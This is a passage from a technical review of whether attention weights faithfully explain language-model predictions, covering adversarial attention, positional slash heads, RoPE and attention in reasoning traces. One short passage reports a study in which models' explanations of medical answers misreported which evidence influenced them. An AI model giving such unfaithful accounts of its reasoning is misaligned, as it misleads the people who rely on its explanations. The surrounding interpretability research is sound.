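The first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, the second is the divergence between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards divergence. Unlike the earlier substitutes, these weights came from one set of learned parameters that had to work for every text.

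Finally, they used attention weights as fixed guides for a simple classifier that processes each word without context. Weights that pick out informative words should help this classifier too. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

| Data set | Original model | Uniform weights | Adversarial model | Simple classifier, original weights | Simple classifier, adversarial weights |
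|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The adversarial models performed about as well as the originals with clearly different attention, which supports Jain and Wallace. Their attention could not move as far without cost, though, and Wiegreffe and Pinter called the earlier result a considerable exaggeration. As guides, the adversarial weights were much worse on three of the four data sets. (The last column uses adversaries with a larger λ than the fourth.)

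The guide experiment shows that the original weights were not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on the words with high weights. A word can help a second classifier because it is informative about the right answer, even if the first model's prediction didn't depend on it.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Much of the disagreement came from two meanings of "explanation". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A plot that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible because readers know that "waste" is a negative word, but it is faithful only if the word produced the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, since it gives readers no reason to doubt it.

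Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the existence of alternative weights is no objection to an explanation that only has to be plausible, and that the proper test of such an explanation is to ask people. They thought alternative weights do matter when an explanation has to be faithful, and that their own adversarial models should concern researchers who need one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) rejects plausibility as a standard and treats its pursuit as an ethical problem. Theory has not settled the matter either. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), both positions rest mainly on experiments.

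The distinction also applies to language models' explanations of their own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) found that some explanations of medical answers misreported which evidence had influenced the model. A match between an attention plot and the model's written reasoning shows only that the plot is plausible.

In a later study, *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) showed 180 participants a classifier's predictions for photographs of birds, with one of eight kinds of explanation or none. This differs from the human test that Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted. Five of the eight kinds were heat maps of important image regions, which did not significantly improve people's ability to predict when the classifier would be right or wrong. Explanations based on concepts, or on what would have changed the prediction, did better. On a scale from 0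 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

The heat maps are called "attention based" in the study, but they came from gradients, perturbations and similar methods, and the classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layer. The study is evidence that showing people which parts of an input matter to a model may not help them predict its behaviour, but it is not direct evidence about the attention weights of a language model.

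### Words that count against the prediction

A faithful importance score should also distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. In a restaurant review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage", attention can highlight either phrase but cannot show which one counts against the prediction. When Liu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring input, the model's confidence moved in the opposite direction from the one raw attention implied in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images.

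Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which is negative if more attention to that input would lower the model's confidence, cut these failures to 2, 3 and 6%. When Liu and colleagues used the size of the gradient but discarded its sign, failures still fell to between 7 and 25%. The missing sign was therefore only part of the problem, and the largest raw attention weight was often on the wrong input. Failures also became more frequent as the researchers added layers, which suggests that raw attention may be less reliable in much deeper models.

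### Results for large language models

Several of the 2019 designs do not transfer well to a language model with dozens of layers. Shuffling the weights of one head among the 1,920 in the model that Bogdan and colleagues studied might change nothing simply because the other heads and the residual stream are still intact. Shuffling all of them would give every later layer inputs unlike any it received in training. Counting changed decisions is also too crude, as Serrano and Smith warned, because a language model chooses among so many next tokens that almost any disturbance may change its choice. Few groups could afford to train a large model eight times to see how much its attention varies.

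The finding about mixed context carries over best to transformers, which combine each word with the rest of the text in every layer. In the 2019 experiments, attention was least informative when a recurrent network had done the same. The reasoning behind the uniform baseline also holds. If a head works equally well with uniform weights, the pattern in its plot cannot explain the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, which defends attention as an explanation, likewise limits its claim to tasks that require contextual information.

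Recent tests on large language models measure changes in output probabilities instead of changes in the model's decision. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested last-layer attention in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They blanked out input tokens at random, with probabilities based on each attribution method's importance scores, and adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of tokens.

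Keeping highly attended tokens preserved the output better than keeping random ones (average scores of 0.46 and 0.49 for the two models, against 0.37 and 0.43). But removing highly attended tokens disturbed the output about as much as removing random ones (0.51 and 0.77, against 0.50 and 0.78). The tokens that last-layer attention picks out are therefore useful to the model but often not necessary, perhaps because the rest of the text contains the same information. Gradient methods did not consistently beat random scores on the removal test either, so attention is not the only method with this weakness.

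Using only the last layer may also be a poor choice, since heads differ greatly in how informative their weights are. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of one player's shortest field goal. One head attended to the lengths of the player's three field goals, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaged over all heads, attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

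"Learning to Attribute with Attention" blocked attention to random parts of the input and measured how much less likely the model's response became, to find out which heads to trust. From 2,000 examples with 32 such ablations each, it learned one coefficient per head and used the coefficients to combine the heads' attention weights into a single score. On new texts, this score predicted the effect of removing a passage about as well as methods that run many ablations on every text. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where simply averaging the heads' weights gave poor predictions. The score also beat averaging for a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, including when the passages were sentences from its reasoning trace.

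Attention weights therefore contain information about what a large model's output depends on. Readers cannot extract it from the plots alone, because the coefficients came from ablations. Once researchers have learned these coefficients for a given model, they can screen new texts for influential passages in less time than one run of the model takes.

A more direct intervention is to raise attention to chosen tokens and see whether the model improves. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every layer and head. At the highest setting, average attention to the tokens rose by 16 to 24%. Two models showed no effect,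 one showed preliminary signs of harm, and in the fourth, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing without controlling it, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, whereas the missing effects were at distances of 40 to 90. They also ran two of the models with only two random seeds. Uniformly increasing attention to commas and prepositions also provides little evidence about a head that attends to one specific number.

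*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) fits short programs to attention heads, replaces the heads with the programs, and measures the model's performance on other tasks. The model performed better with the programs than with the same heads removed, so the programs had captured something about those heads that the model uses. The experiment does not test whether the attention weights themselves are an explanation.

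## What diagonal and local patterns say about reasoning

The most common pattern in attention plots of reasoning traces is a bright diagonal band, where tokens attend to themselves or to the few tokens before them. Because each step in a trace builds on earlier ones, the band could reflect the model following its own argument, but that interpretation needs evidence that the band would look different if there were no argument to follow.

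### A typical inference

In *Tracing Thought Processes in Large Language Models*, a student report from the University of British Columbia, Wang, Medhat and colleagues studied which parts of a trace support a model's answer. They gave a DeepSeek reasoning model science questions from a standard benchmark and some synthetic problems, then averaged the attention weights over the 32 heads of its last layer. They ranked the trace's tokens, and fixed-length segments of it, by how much attention they received from the final answer token. They planned to repeat this for each highly ranked token to build a tree, with the answer at the root and the steps that support each node one level below it.

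The tree never grew beyond one level, because tokens within the trace attended mostly to their immediate predecessors. The answer token attended mostly to the beginning and end of the trace, which the students call "bookending", and in fewer cases also to sentences in the middle. They concluded that the consistency of these patterns reflects "the sequential reasoning nature of generative models", and that the initial premises and concluding deductions play a decisive role in the answer.

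The students acknowledge that the tree failed and that the word "Okay" attracts a lot of attention although it has no bearing on any answer. They also want to examine earlier layers. Their observations are probably accurate, since published studies report similar ones. But they compared the plots only with each other, so a pattern that appears for every question could come from the reasoning or from something all long texts share.

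The row that Wang and colleagues used may also be a problem. They define their scores as the attention from the final answer token to the trace. If their code matches that definition, the scores come from the step after the model wrote the answer.

### What position alone predicts

An attention sink at the start and a preference for recent tokens would together produce bookending in any long text. The students' examples fit this. When they asked the model for a random number, the first word of the trace, "Okay", was one of the two places that received the most attention. Much of that attention came from one head, which the students suspected was uninformative. A different head attended more to the concluding tokens. The students did not measure value vectors, so it is unclear whether "Okay" was a sink, but Wong and colleagues found sinks inside the traces of another DeepSeek model.

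*Found in the Middle* (2024) reports a similar pattern for prompts with several documents. The study averaged attention over all layers, all heads and all the tokens of each document. Documents near the beginning and end of the prompt received more attention than those in the middle. Shuffling the documents did not change this, so the extra attention depended on a document's position rather than its content.

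Two theoretical papers explain why the start and end of the input have an advantage. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the causal mask increasingly favours early positions as layers accumulate, while encodings such as RoPE favour nearby tokens within each layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also accounts for the residual stream. Across 30 combinations of model and data set, its version of attention rollout came about 85% closer to the measured influence of input tokens than versions that ignored the residual stream or gave it a fixed share.

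Even without training, a network can favour the first and last tokens. Suppose a network has two layers and three tokens, and every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and its predecessors. Rollout, which weights attention and the residual stream equally, attributes 0.32 of the last token's output to the first token, 0.24 to the middle one and 0.44 to the last token itself. The first token contributes more than the middle one because it also reaches the last token indirectly, through the middle one. The last token contributes the most because the residual stream carries its own vector forward.

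*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derived the general formula and checked it on a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. For texts of 2,048 tokens, it measured how strongly the final vector at the last position responds to each input token. The response was high at both ends of the text and low in the middle, and the positions ranked almost exactly as predicted (rank correlation 0.99). Switching off RoPE made hardly any difference. The trained version of the model showed the same overall shape, plus spikes where one document ended and the next began. The first word of a reasoning trace also follows a boundary, the marker that opens the reasoning, and this might contribute to the prominence of "Okay".

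Chowdhury's result concerns influence through the whole network, not the attention weights in a plot. His theory does not explain the bright ends in the students' last-layer plot, because each row of an untrained model's attention plot is nearly flat. But it weakens the inference from that plot that the start and end of a trace are decisive, since even an untrained network depends most on the two ends of its input.

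Attention to the end of a trace is particularly hard to interpret because the end is both close to the answer and relevant to it. The same bright segment would appear whether the model attends to those tokens because they contain the conclusion or merely because they are recent. Telling these explanations apart requires a trace whose conclusion is not at the end.

### Slash patterns on random text

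The students' other observation, that tokens attend to their immediate predecessors, is the one for which researchers have the best control. Cheng and colleagues asked whether slash patterns depend on the text at all. They began by measuring how bright a diagonal is. The slash score of a head at offset Δ is the average weight that tokens give to the token Δ positions back:

slash score(Δ) = average of a(i, i − Δ) over all rows i > Δ and all prompts

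They computed the score for every head in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 500 prompts from a long-document benchmark, each cut to 6,000 tokens. They left out the first four positions because attention sinks there would have distorted the averages. They called a head slash-dominant if it scored at least 0.1 at some offset. A head that spread its attention evenly would score only about 0.001 at short offsets, so a diagonal must be nearly a hundred times brighter than that to qualify. All three models had slash-dominant heads at offsets below 5. The diagonals at offsets of several hundred or more are far fainter, with scores on the order of 0.001, only a few times what even attention would produce at that distance.

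The same heads produced the same diagonals when the documents were replaced with random text. This test used another 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, with every token drawn independently from the whole vocabulary. The heads' scores were generally as high as on real documents or higher, and most heads kept at least half of their original score.

If a head's diagonal is just as bright on a string of random tokens, which contains no phrases, steps or argument, then seeing that diagonal in a plot of a reasoning trace is no evidence that the model is following the reasoning.

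Models learn to produce the diagonal pattern during training. An untrained network of the same design attends almost evenly and has no bright diagonals, so Cheng and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the pattern as intrinsic to the architecture. They themselves prove that gradient descent creates a slash head in a small two-layer transformer under certain conditions. After training, however, the pattern no longer depends on the prompt.

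### How the words drop out of the calculation

A head computes its scores from queries and keys, which normally vary from token to token but hardly vary in slash-dominant heads. Cheng and colleagues measured how much of the total squared length of the queries and keys lies along a single direction before RoPE rotates them. In each model, this share averaged above 90% for either the queries or the keys of slash-dominant heads, and it was lower in other heads. The lengths of the vectors in slash-dominant heads were also nearly constant.

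The vectors that enter the head still differ greatly between tokens, so the uniformity must arise when the head converts them into queries and keys. The researchers identified two causes in the first layer. Qwen2.5 adds a fixed vector to every query and key that is large enough to outweigh the token's own contribution. In Gemma and Llama, the initial vectors of all tokens share a component in one direction, and the head mainly extracts that component.

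If all queries are alike and all keys are alike, only RoPE can make one score differ from another. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed as the position increases. Each pair then contributes a cosine of the distance between the two tokens, and the score is the sum of these cosines:

sᵢⱼ = A₁ cos(θ₁(i − j) + φ₁) + A₂ cos(θ₂(i − j) + φ₂) + …

Here θ is the rotation speed, or frequency, of a pair of dimensions. The amplitude A and the phase φ depend on the queries and keys, which vary little between tokens, so A and φ are almost the same for every pair of tokens. The head attends most strongly at the distance where the peaks of the cosines line up.

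Suppose a head has just two frequencies, 1 and 0.5, both with an amplitude of 4, and phases that make both cosines peak when the distance d is 1. The score is then 4 cos(d − 1) + 4 cos(0.5(d − 1)).

| Distance back | First cosine term | Second cosine term | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 2.16 | 3.51 | 5.67 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 3.51 | 5.67 | 0.08 |
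| 3 | −1.66 | 2.16 | 0.50 | under 0.001 |
| 4 | −3.96 | 0.28 | −3.68 | under 0.001 |

This head gives the previous token about 0.84 of the attention weight whatever the words are, because the calculation doesn't use the words. Its plot therefore shows a bright line just below the main diagonal whether the text is a proof, a shopping list or random characters.

Real heads have many more frequencies, 64 in Qwen2.5-7B. To find which matter, Cheng and colleagues left a few pairs unrotated and measured the slash scores again. Leaving fast-rotating pairs unrotated lowered the scores most, and leaving slow ones unrotated had the least effect. Fast rotation helps produce a sharp diagonal because the cosine changes noticeably from one position to the next.

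### Diagonals that repeat

The previous token gets a weight of 0.84 only while the text is short. Both cosines come close to their peaks again about 13 tokens further back, so the tokens 13 and 14 positions back score 7.2 and 7.5. Once a row is long enough to include them, the previous token's weight falls to 0.44 and the plot shows a second bright band.

*WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls such lines "ghost" sub-diagonals. It proves that a head whose queries are all identical and whose keys are all identical always has infinitely many of them, because its highest score recurs almost exactly at ever greater distances, however many frequencies the head uses. It also reports ghosts in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, where a head that attends mainly to the previous token spreads a considerable part of its attention over many fainter diagonals. These diagonals remain visible in an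 average over 100 book extracts of 4,096 tokens.

The remedy is to count each pair of numbers towards the attention score only up to the distance at which the pair completes one full rotation. This removed the ghost lines without retraining and raised scores in four of five models on HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 35.7 to 40.0. The change affects every head that uses these rotations, so the gain does not prove that the ghost lines were harmful. But the models evidently worked without them, and a reader who took one for a link between distant steps would have been interpreting a side effect of the position encoding.

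### Where content can still enter

Even so, not every diagonal is purely positional. A head can meet the threshold of 0.1 with up to 90% of its attention elsewhere. If both amplitudes of the two-frequency head are lowered to 1, the last token in a 12-token text gives the previous token a weight of 0.35. If the token three positions back also matches the query in content, and the match adds 3 to its score, that token gets 0.53 and the previous one falls to 0.17. This is still above the threshold, so the head could count as slash-dominant even though, on this row, it attends mainly to a token chosen for its content.

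In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025), Urrutia, Salas and colleagues separate the influences of position and content in a single head by swapping two blocks of a text and checking where the attention goes. Suppose the blocks received average weights of 0.30 and 0.05 before the swap. The head behaves positionally if the 0.30 stays in the same place afterwards, and symbolically if it moves with the words. The researchers repeat this for many pairs of blocks and compute a positional score and a symbolic score, which can both be high only if the head's attention is nearly uniform.

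They applied the test to a small Gemma 2 model, using prompts that listed 256 people and their favourite colours and then asked about one of them. Heads in early layers were mostly positional, and heads in late layers were more symbolic. This is a reason to choose the last layer, as the students did, although averaging over its heads would mix positional and symbolic ones. Heads also scored as more symbolic when the question was about someone near the start of the list than someone near the end, so one prompt is not enough to classify a head.

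Positional attention can also be part of a reasoning procedure. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer model with one head per layer to follow a chain of numbers back to a letter, which is the answer. If the last token is "2", the model has to go back two positions. If it finds another number there, it goes back by that many positions, and so on for up to four jumps.

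The trained model solved this task with positional heads. At each number, a head attended to the token that many positions back and copied it if it was a letter. The next layer could copy the letter one jump further towards the end of the text, and symbolic heads preserved the answer through the remaining layers. The model first learned to make one jump, then two, three and four, as more positional heads formed. A parallel task, where letters rather than numbers pointed to the next item, needed only symbolic heads.

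These positional heads carry out the steps of the task, but they don't produce a constant diagonal. Their keys are aligned, as in a slash head, but their queries vary with the number, so the offset depends on the input, with "2" attending two tokens back and "4" attending four. Such heads may be rare in ordinary traces, which seldom state how many tokens back the next relevant item is, but the experiment shows that a positional head can still be relevant to reasoning.

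### A local pattern that follows the text

Li and colleagues make the best case that patterns near the diagonal reveal something about reasoning. Their averaged map of short-reach heads has a sawtooth edge, and they argue that its teeth mark the points where a model plans its next step. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason, and prompted it to solve school-level mathematics problems step by step.

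They measured the sawtooth with a quantity called windowed average attention distance (WAAD):

WAAD(t) = sum over all s ≤ t of a(t, s) × min(t − s, W)

The weights a(t, s) come from the averaged map of short-reach heads, and W is 10, so any token more than ten positions back counts as ten back. Suppose a token in the middle of a phrase gives 0.1 of its attention to itself, 0.8 to the previous token and 0.1 to the one before that. Its WAAD is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. If the first token of the next phrase gives 0.1 to itself, 0.5 to the previous token and 0.4 to a token 30 positions back, its WAAD is 0.5 + 4.0 = 4.5. A head with a perfect slash at offset 1 would have a WAAD of 1 at every token, so WAAD stays the same along a constant diagonal and changes when attention shifts to nearer or more distant tokens within the ten-position limit.

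A companion measure, future attention influence (FAI), applies to the averaged map of long-reach heads and shows how much later tokens attend to a given token:

FAI(s) = average of a(t, s) over later tokens t within a chosen range

Across 70 problems, the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, averaged 0.361 at WAAD peaks and 0.239 over all response tokens. 52.5% of FAI peaks fell on or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 36.9% when the researchers shuffled the peak positions. They infer a two-step pattern in which the model attends to earlier text to prepare an introductory word, then produces an "anchor" token that later reasoning repeatedly attends to.

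To test whether the anchors matter, the researchers replaced single tokens with the model's other likely choices at the same position and let the model continue. The new and original continuations shared an average of 0.534 of their distinct content words after replacements at high-FAI tokens, and 0.631 after replacements at low-FAI tokens. The high-FAI replacement caused the greater change in 87% of trials.

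The sawtooth is much stronger evidence than an unexplained bright band because it varies with the text, its variation is related to the model's uncertainty, and the researchers intervened. Some patterns near the diagonal therefore carry information about the input.

It is less clear whether the sawtooth shows planning. In almost any writing, the first word of a phrase is harder to predict than the rest, so heads that track phrases would produce both the sawtooth and its link with entropy even in a recipe or a news report. The researchers' extra experiments give this explanation some support. Entropy was also higher at WAAD peaks when the model answered general knowledge questions (by 35%, compared with 51% in mathematics) and when they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. They take this as a sign that the rhythm is a general feature of how models reason, but it could equally well be a general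 feature of how models process phrases.

A high WAAD does not necessarily mean that the model used distant text, either. When nothing nearby matches, a head can send its attention to a sink at the start of the text, like the apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues described. Its WAAD would then jump towards 10 even though it retrieved nothing. Restricting the analysis to heads with a short average reach reduces this problem but does not rule it out. Li and colleagues also define a token's WAAD by its own row, so the long-range attention at the start of a phrase occurs after the model has chosen the introductory word and cannot have influenced that choice.

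The replacement test concerns FAI, so it provides little evidence about the sawtooth, and the replaced tokens differed in more than the attention they received. In one of the paper's examples, the model had begun its response by restating how much someone spends on yogurt over 30 days. Changing the high-FAI word "much" to "long" created a different question, which the model then answered. Changing the low-FAI word "over" to "in" changed nothing else. A reader could have predicted both results from the wording, without an attention plot. A stricter test would compare high-FAI and low-FAI tokens at similar points in the response and with similar entropy, using replacements that change the meaning equally.

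### What the training gains prove

Li and colleagues also used the measures to train models. They started from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several responses to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit or blame. The researchers multiplied that credit or blame by 1.5 for selected tokens, usually the top 40% by one of their measures. The "local" version selected tokens where WAAD changed sharply, the "global" version selected tokens with high FAI, and the "coupled" version combined the two. As controls, they applied the same multiplier to random tokens and to high-entropy tokens.

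| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown, 4B model | Five mathematics tests, 8B model | ZebraLogic, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 39.4 | 83.9 |
| Random | 55.0 | 39.6 | 89.3 |
| High entropy | 57.7 | 40.1 | 90.3 |
| Local | 59.9 | 41.3 | 91.4 |
| Global | 60.4 | 42.1 | 93.2 |
| Coupled | 63.1 | 43.2 | 93.5 |

The scores are percentages. Countdown problems require an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and ZebraLogic puzzles require arranging things according to clues. The mathematics column shows results for responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

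The study's controls are a strength because they show how much of each gain comes from the attention measures. On the mathematics tests, random credit accounts for 0.2 of the 3.8 points gained by coupled credit. On ZebraLogic it accounts for 5.4 of 9.6, so more than half of that improvement does not depend on which tokens receive the bonus. When the researchers instead gave extra credit to the 40% of tokens that ranked lowest, the mathematics average fell from 39.4 to 37.6 for the local measure, 33.1 for the global one and 32.5 for the two combined. The rankings evidently contain information about where credit helps.

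The gains depend on measurement details. In the 4-billion-parameter model, coupled credit raised the mathematics average from 37.1 to 39.2 with the selected heads, but lowered it to 36.5 with attention averaged over all heads, and to 35.1 with maps drawn from the whole network instead of its middle third. The result for averaged heads supports the earlier warning about averaging. For local credit, a window of 10 gave 38.6, while windows of 5 and 20 gave 37.2 and 37.0, about the same as no extra credit. The settings used in the main results scored best on these same tests, so selection may have inflated the gains somewhat.

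A training gain shows that a measure finds tokens where extra credit is useful, but not why it is useful there. A response can still go in different directions at the first word of a phrase, so concentrating credit there might help even if the model plans nothing at that point. Finding phrase boundaries with a parser, without using attention, might work equally well. The high-entropy control comes closest to testing this, and its lower scores suggest that attention adds something beyond the model's uncertainty. None of the published controls directly compares the attention measures with phrase boundaries.

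The researchers interpret their results more strongly in some places than in others, and the experiments support the more modest interpretation. When discussing the replacement test, they write that FAI reflects a capacity that causally governs the model's planning. Later, when discussing the method's scope, they say that they do not treat attention maps as complete causal accounts, and that the rhythm is a regularity useful for assigning credit, not a complete theory of how language models reason.

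### Controls for a claim about a diagonal

A constant diagonal is a property of the head and can be predicted without seeing the text, so finding one in the plot of a particular trace adds no information about that trace. The head may still be essential to the computation, since other heads can build on what it copies, and some previous-token heads matter when a model checks its own work. But if attention in a row reaches further back than usual, or the offset changes with the token, something in the input must have caused it.

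One way to isolate departures from a head's usual positional pattern is to average its weights at each distance over many unrelated texts and subtract that average from the plot. *Found in the Middle* used a similar correction for documents in a prompt. According to Chowdhury, removing the positional part of the attention made models significantly better at using information in the middle of the prompt. The weights that remain after subtraction could reflect phrasing, repetition or an attention sink as well as reasoning.

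The first control to run, following the design of Cheng and colleagues, is the same measurement on sequences of random tokens as long as the trace. If the diagonal is as bright as it was on the trace, it is positional. A difference shows only that the head responds to some property of real text, so it is worth also testing ordinary prose without reasoning, such as a travel report, to see whether the pattern is specific to traces.

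A researcher can test whether the diagonal band reflects the argument by cutting a finished trace into steps, rearranging them, and passing the result through the model. If each step now attends mainly to whichever step precedes it, the band does not reflect the argument. If attention follows a step's premises to their new places, it depends on content, and the scores of Urrutia and colleagues can measure how much. Moving the concluding sentence into the middle of the trace would test bookending in the same way. However, a rearranged trace is unusual text and may change the model's behaviour in other ways, so swapping two steps at a time is safer than shuffling all of them.

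The third control is a comparable model without reasoning training, ideally the one from which developers made the reasoning model. Both should process the same finished trace, because their own responses would differ in length and style. A pattern that appears in both cannot be a product of reasoning training. Li and colleagues have already shown this for the sawtooth, which they found in a base model. Whether reasoning training produced the patterns in the student report is still unknown, but Wang and colleagues could run all three controls on the traces they already have, with one pass through a model for each text.

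## What researchers have read from the attention maps of reasoning models

Attention that depends on content is more likely to show signs of reasoning than a fixed diagonal, and researchers studied it before reasoning models existed. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) studied models that answer in a single token without writing any steps. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, and averaged its attention over heads. The last token attended to the k smallest numbers in the lower layers and to the k-th smallest, which is the answer, in the top layers.

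Hou and colleagues call this two-step procedure a reasoning tree. To measure how much of the tree the maps contained, they used a simple classifier that predicts each number's place in the tree from the most similar labelled examples. They scaled the scores so that 0 means no better than the same classifier applied to an untrained network and 100 means perfect. The scores were between 77 and 94, depending on k, for picking out the k smallest numbers, and between 88 and 98 for picking the answer from among them. Before fine-tuning, when GPT-2 could not do the task, the scores were at most 26 and 21, respectively.

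They also found that removing the 10% of heads most selective for a number's size sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% most selective for its position in the list hardly changed it. The model therefore needs the heads that respond to size. This is weaker evidence that it follows the tree, since any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to compare sizes.

The maps were less informative for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles made of facts and rules in plain English. As the number of statements in a puzzle rose from 4 to 24, the score for picking out the useful ones from the maps dropped from 45 to 9, while the model's accuracy dropped only from 95% to 86%. The averaged maps no longer showed which statements the model needed to solve the larger puzzles.

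### How answer tokens divide their attention

A reasoning model writes down its steps in a reasoning trace, so researchers can study how the answer draws on them. Zhang and colleagues studied three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the models were about 10 percentage points more accurate when they wrote a trace than when the researchers made them skip it. The trace evidently helps, but the comparison doesn't show how.

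For each model, they then took 100 responses to MATH-500 and 100 to WildBench, a collection of real user requests. They split each text into six segments: the start-of-text token, the question with its instructions, the opening marker, the trace, the closing marker and the answer. They averaged attention over all answer tokens, layers and heads, and added up the attention each segment received. Answer tokens attended most to other answer tokens, then to the trace, and considerably less to the question. The start-of-text token received a noticeable share, as an attention sink would, and the two markers received almost nothing.

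Adding up attention in this way gives long segments larger totals. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and its trace has 1,500, and the model has written 150 tokens of the answer. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives 86% to the trace, 9% to the answer and 6% to the question. Zhang and colleagues found heads much like this in the earliest layers, including one in the first layer of the Llama-based model, and warned that these heads' large totals for the trace reflect its length. *FROST* (2026) describes a similar contrast between layers in Phi-4-Reasoning, where attention is nearly uniform in shallow layers and more selective in deeper ones, though its example is a single school mathematics question.

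Dividing each segment's total by its length would remove this bias. The attention to the answer would then stand out even more, because answers received more total attention than traces despite usually being much shorter.

The choice of segments also affects the measured shares. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, report nearly the opposite split for the smallest of the three models, with 71% of attention going to the question and 29% to the trace. They measured only the final answer token, on 15 problems. Their two shares add up to 100%, so the start-of-text token has no separate share. If they counted that token as part of the question, an attention sink could account for much of the 71%.

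### Lines that follow the trace

Zhang and colleagues ranked all heads by how much attention they pass from the answer to the reasoning trace, and named the top ten in each model reasoning-focus heads. These were mostly in the middle layers (8 to 16 in the Llama-based model, 14 to 22 in the larger Qwen-based model and 12 to 20 in the smaller one). Eight of the ten were also in the top ten on WildBench, so the ranking does not depend much on the subject.

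For each model, they plotted one such head on three problems. Most plots contain the slanted line described earlier, which often ends near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model has finished a solution and starts checking it or trying another. Several also have parallel lines that begin and end at such words. In others, the line continues past the first "wait", which the researchers attribute to the model rechecking a single step mid-solution. They conclude that these heads track the reasoning, detect several solution paths and try to incorporate them into the answer.

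Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, looked for the same line in many more responses. They used two of the same models and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on school mathematics problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. For each answer token, they computed the average position in the trace that it attends to:

yᵢ = t₁pᵢ₁ + t₂pᵢ₂ + … + t_T pᵢ_T

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of answer token i's attention to the trace that goes to trace token j, and tⱼ is that token's position on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer token gives half to position 0.2 and half to position 0.4, its average is 0.3, so the average can fall on a passage that received no attention. In correct solutions, the average moved steadily forward as the answer progressed. Maps averaged over 100 correct solutions per model still showed a diagonal band, and 40 solutions to MATH-500 problems showed a broader,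 less regular one.

Three annotators then judged whether 200 solutions from the Llama-based model showed this orderly pattern. They agreed on 197. Of the 162 solutions with the pattern, 159 were correct, compared with 12 of the 35 without it. In a second sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the pattern appeared in 48 of the correct ones and 4 of the incorrect ones.

The association is strong, and Chen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of internal certainty. But wrong answers tend to follow confused traces, which are hard to retell in order. In one of their examples, the trace goes back and forth between 22 and 35 before settling on 35, which is correct, but the model then gives a wrong answer. The plot has no slanted line, which could mean that the model failed to read its trace properly or only that the answer did not restate it. Comparing correct and incorrect answers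 that restate their traces equally closely would help to distinguish these explanations.

They also tried to use the pattern to improve answers by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes. They computed the vector from the difference between correct solutions with orderly attention and incorrect ones without it. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by up to 2.6 percentage points, but much of the gain does not depend on attention. In the Llama-based model, the simplest kind of steering raised accuracy from 85.8% to 86.7% when the vector came from randomly chosen correct and incorrect solutions, and to 88.1% when they also selected the solutions by attention. Steering only the answer, the part the pattern concerns, gave 86.6%. That is about 11 more of the 1,319 test problems than the unsteered model solved, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

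### Copying the trace or using it

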